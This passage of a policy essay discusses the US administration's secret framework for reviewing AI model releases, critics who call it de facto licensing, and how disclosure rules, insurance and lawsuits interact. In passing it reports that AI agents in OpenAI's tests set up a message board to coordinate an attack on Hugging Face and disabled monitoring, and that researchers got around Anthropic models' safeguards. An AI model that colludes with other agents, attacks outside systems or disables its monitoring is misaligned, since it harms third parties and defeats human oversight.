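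Officials finished the voluntary framework around the end of July. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Industry executives have said skipping the government review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, 2026).

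The public can't read the Trump administration's rules for releasing AI models. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. In October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the large companies that have seen the framework.

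Critics on the left and the right say the review is compulsory in practice. The liberal Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call it licensing. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could secretly use the same power to help a favoured company or give one political party early access to a model.

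The review is therefore a weak example of regulation without a statute. Developers comply largely because the government has shown that it can use an export law against them. That law was not designed for reviewing AI models, so developers have no published standard to meet and no clear procedure for appeal. A purpose-built licensing statute would normally provide both, limiting the regulator as well as the companies. But the government acted much faster than Congress could have. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

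A review of releases also misses much of what happens inside a developer. News that the government had cleared GPT-5.6 came out on July 8. That evening, agents in OpenAI's tests set up the message board they later used to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face.

### Combinations that help and combinations that hurt

Auditors are more useful when they report to someone who can act, such as a safety committee or an insurer. They would still need funding, and in a Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen suggests that developers pay into a separate nonprofit fund that supports evaluators.

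A law that only requires disclosure can strengthen several tools at once. From 1987, American factories had to publish their toxic releases. State emission rates then converged, with Montana the only exception, and Maxwell and colleagues cautiously suggest that disclosure had made regulation a more credible threat in most states. Researchers later used the same data to test whether Responsible Care worked. If AI developers had to publish comparable incident reports, insurers could use them to set premiums, customers could compare suppliers, and legislators could check whether a pledge was working.

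However, lawsuits can discourage voluntary disclosure. Bonta's case against OpenAI cites the company's own announcement that its agents had disabled monitoring. Other developers may decide to publish less. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem, because developers would break the law by keeping quiet. Legislators could instead protect developers from being sued over what they report, but victims might then lose valid claims.

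Protection from lawsuits can also weaken insurance. If an IVO's certificate stopped victims from suing, the developer's insurer would have less to lose from an accident and less reason to inspect the company. Connecticut's version stops short of immunity, so it should weaken that incentive less.

Unpredictable government power may do the most to discourage developers from being candid. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for almost three weeks after another American company told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. A developer that finds a similar weakness in its own model now has a reason to fix it without telling anyone. Published rules could reduce that temptation by stating how soon a developer can return its model to the market after reporting and fixing a weakness.
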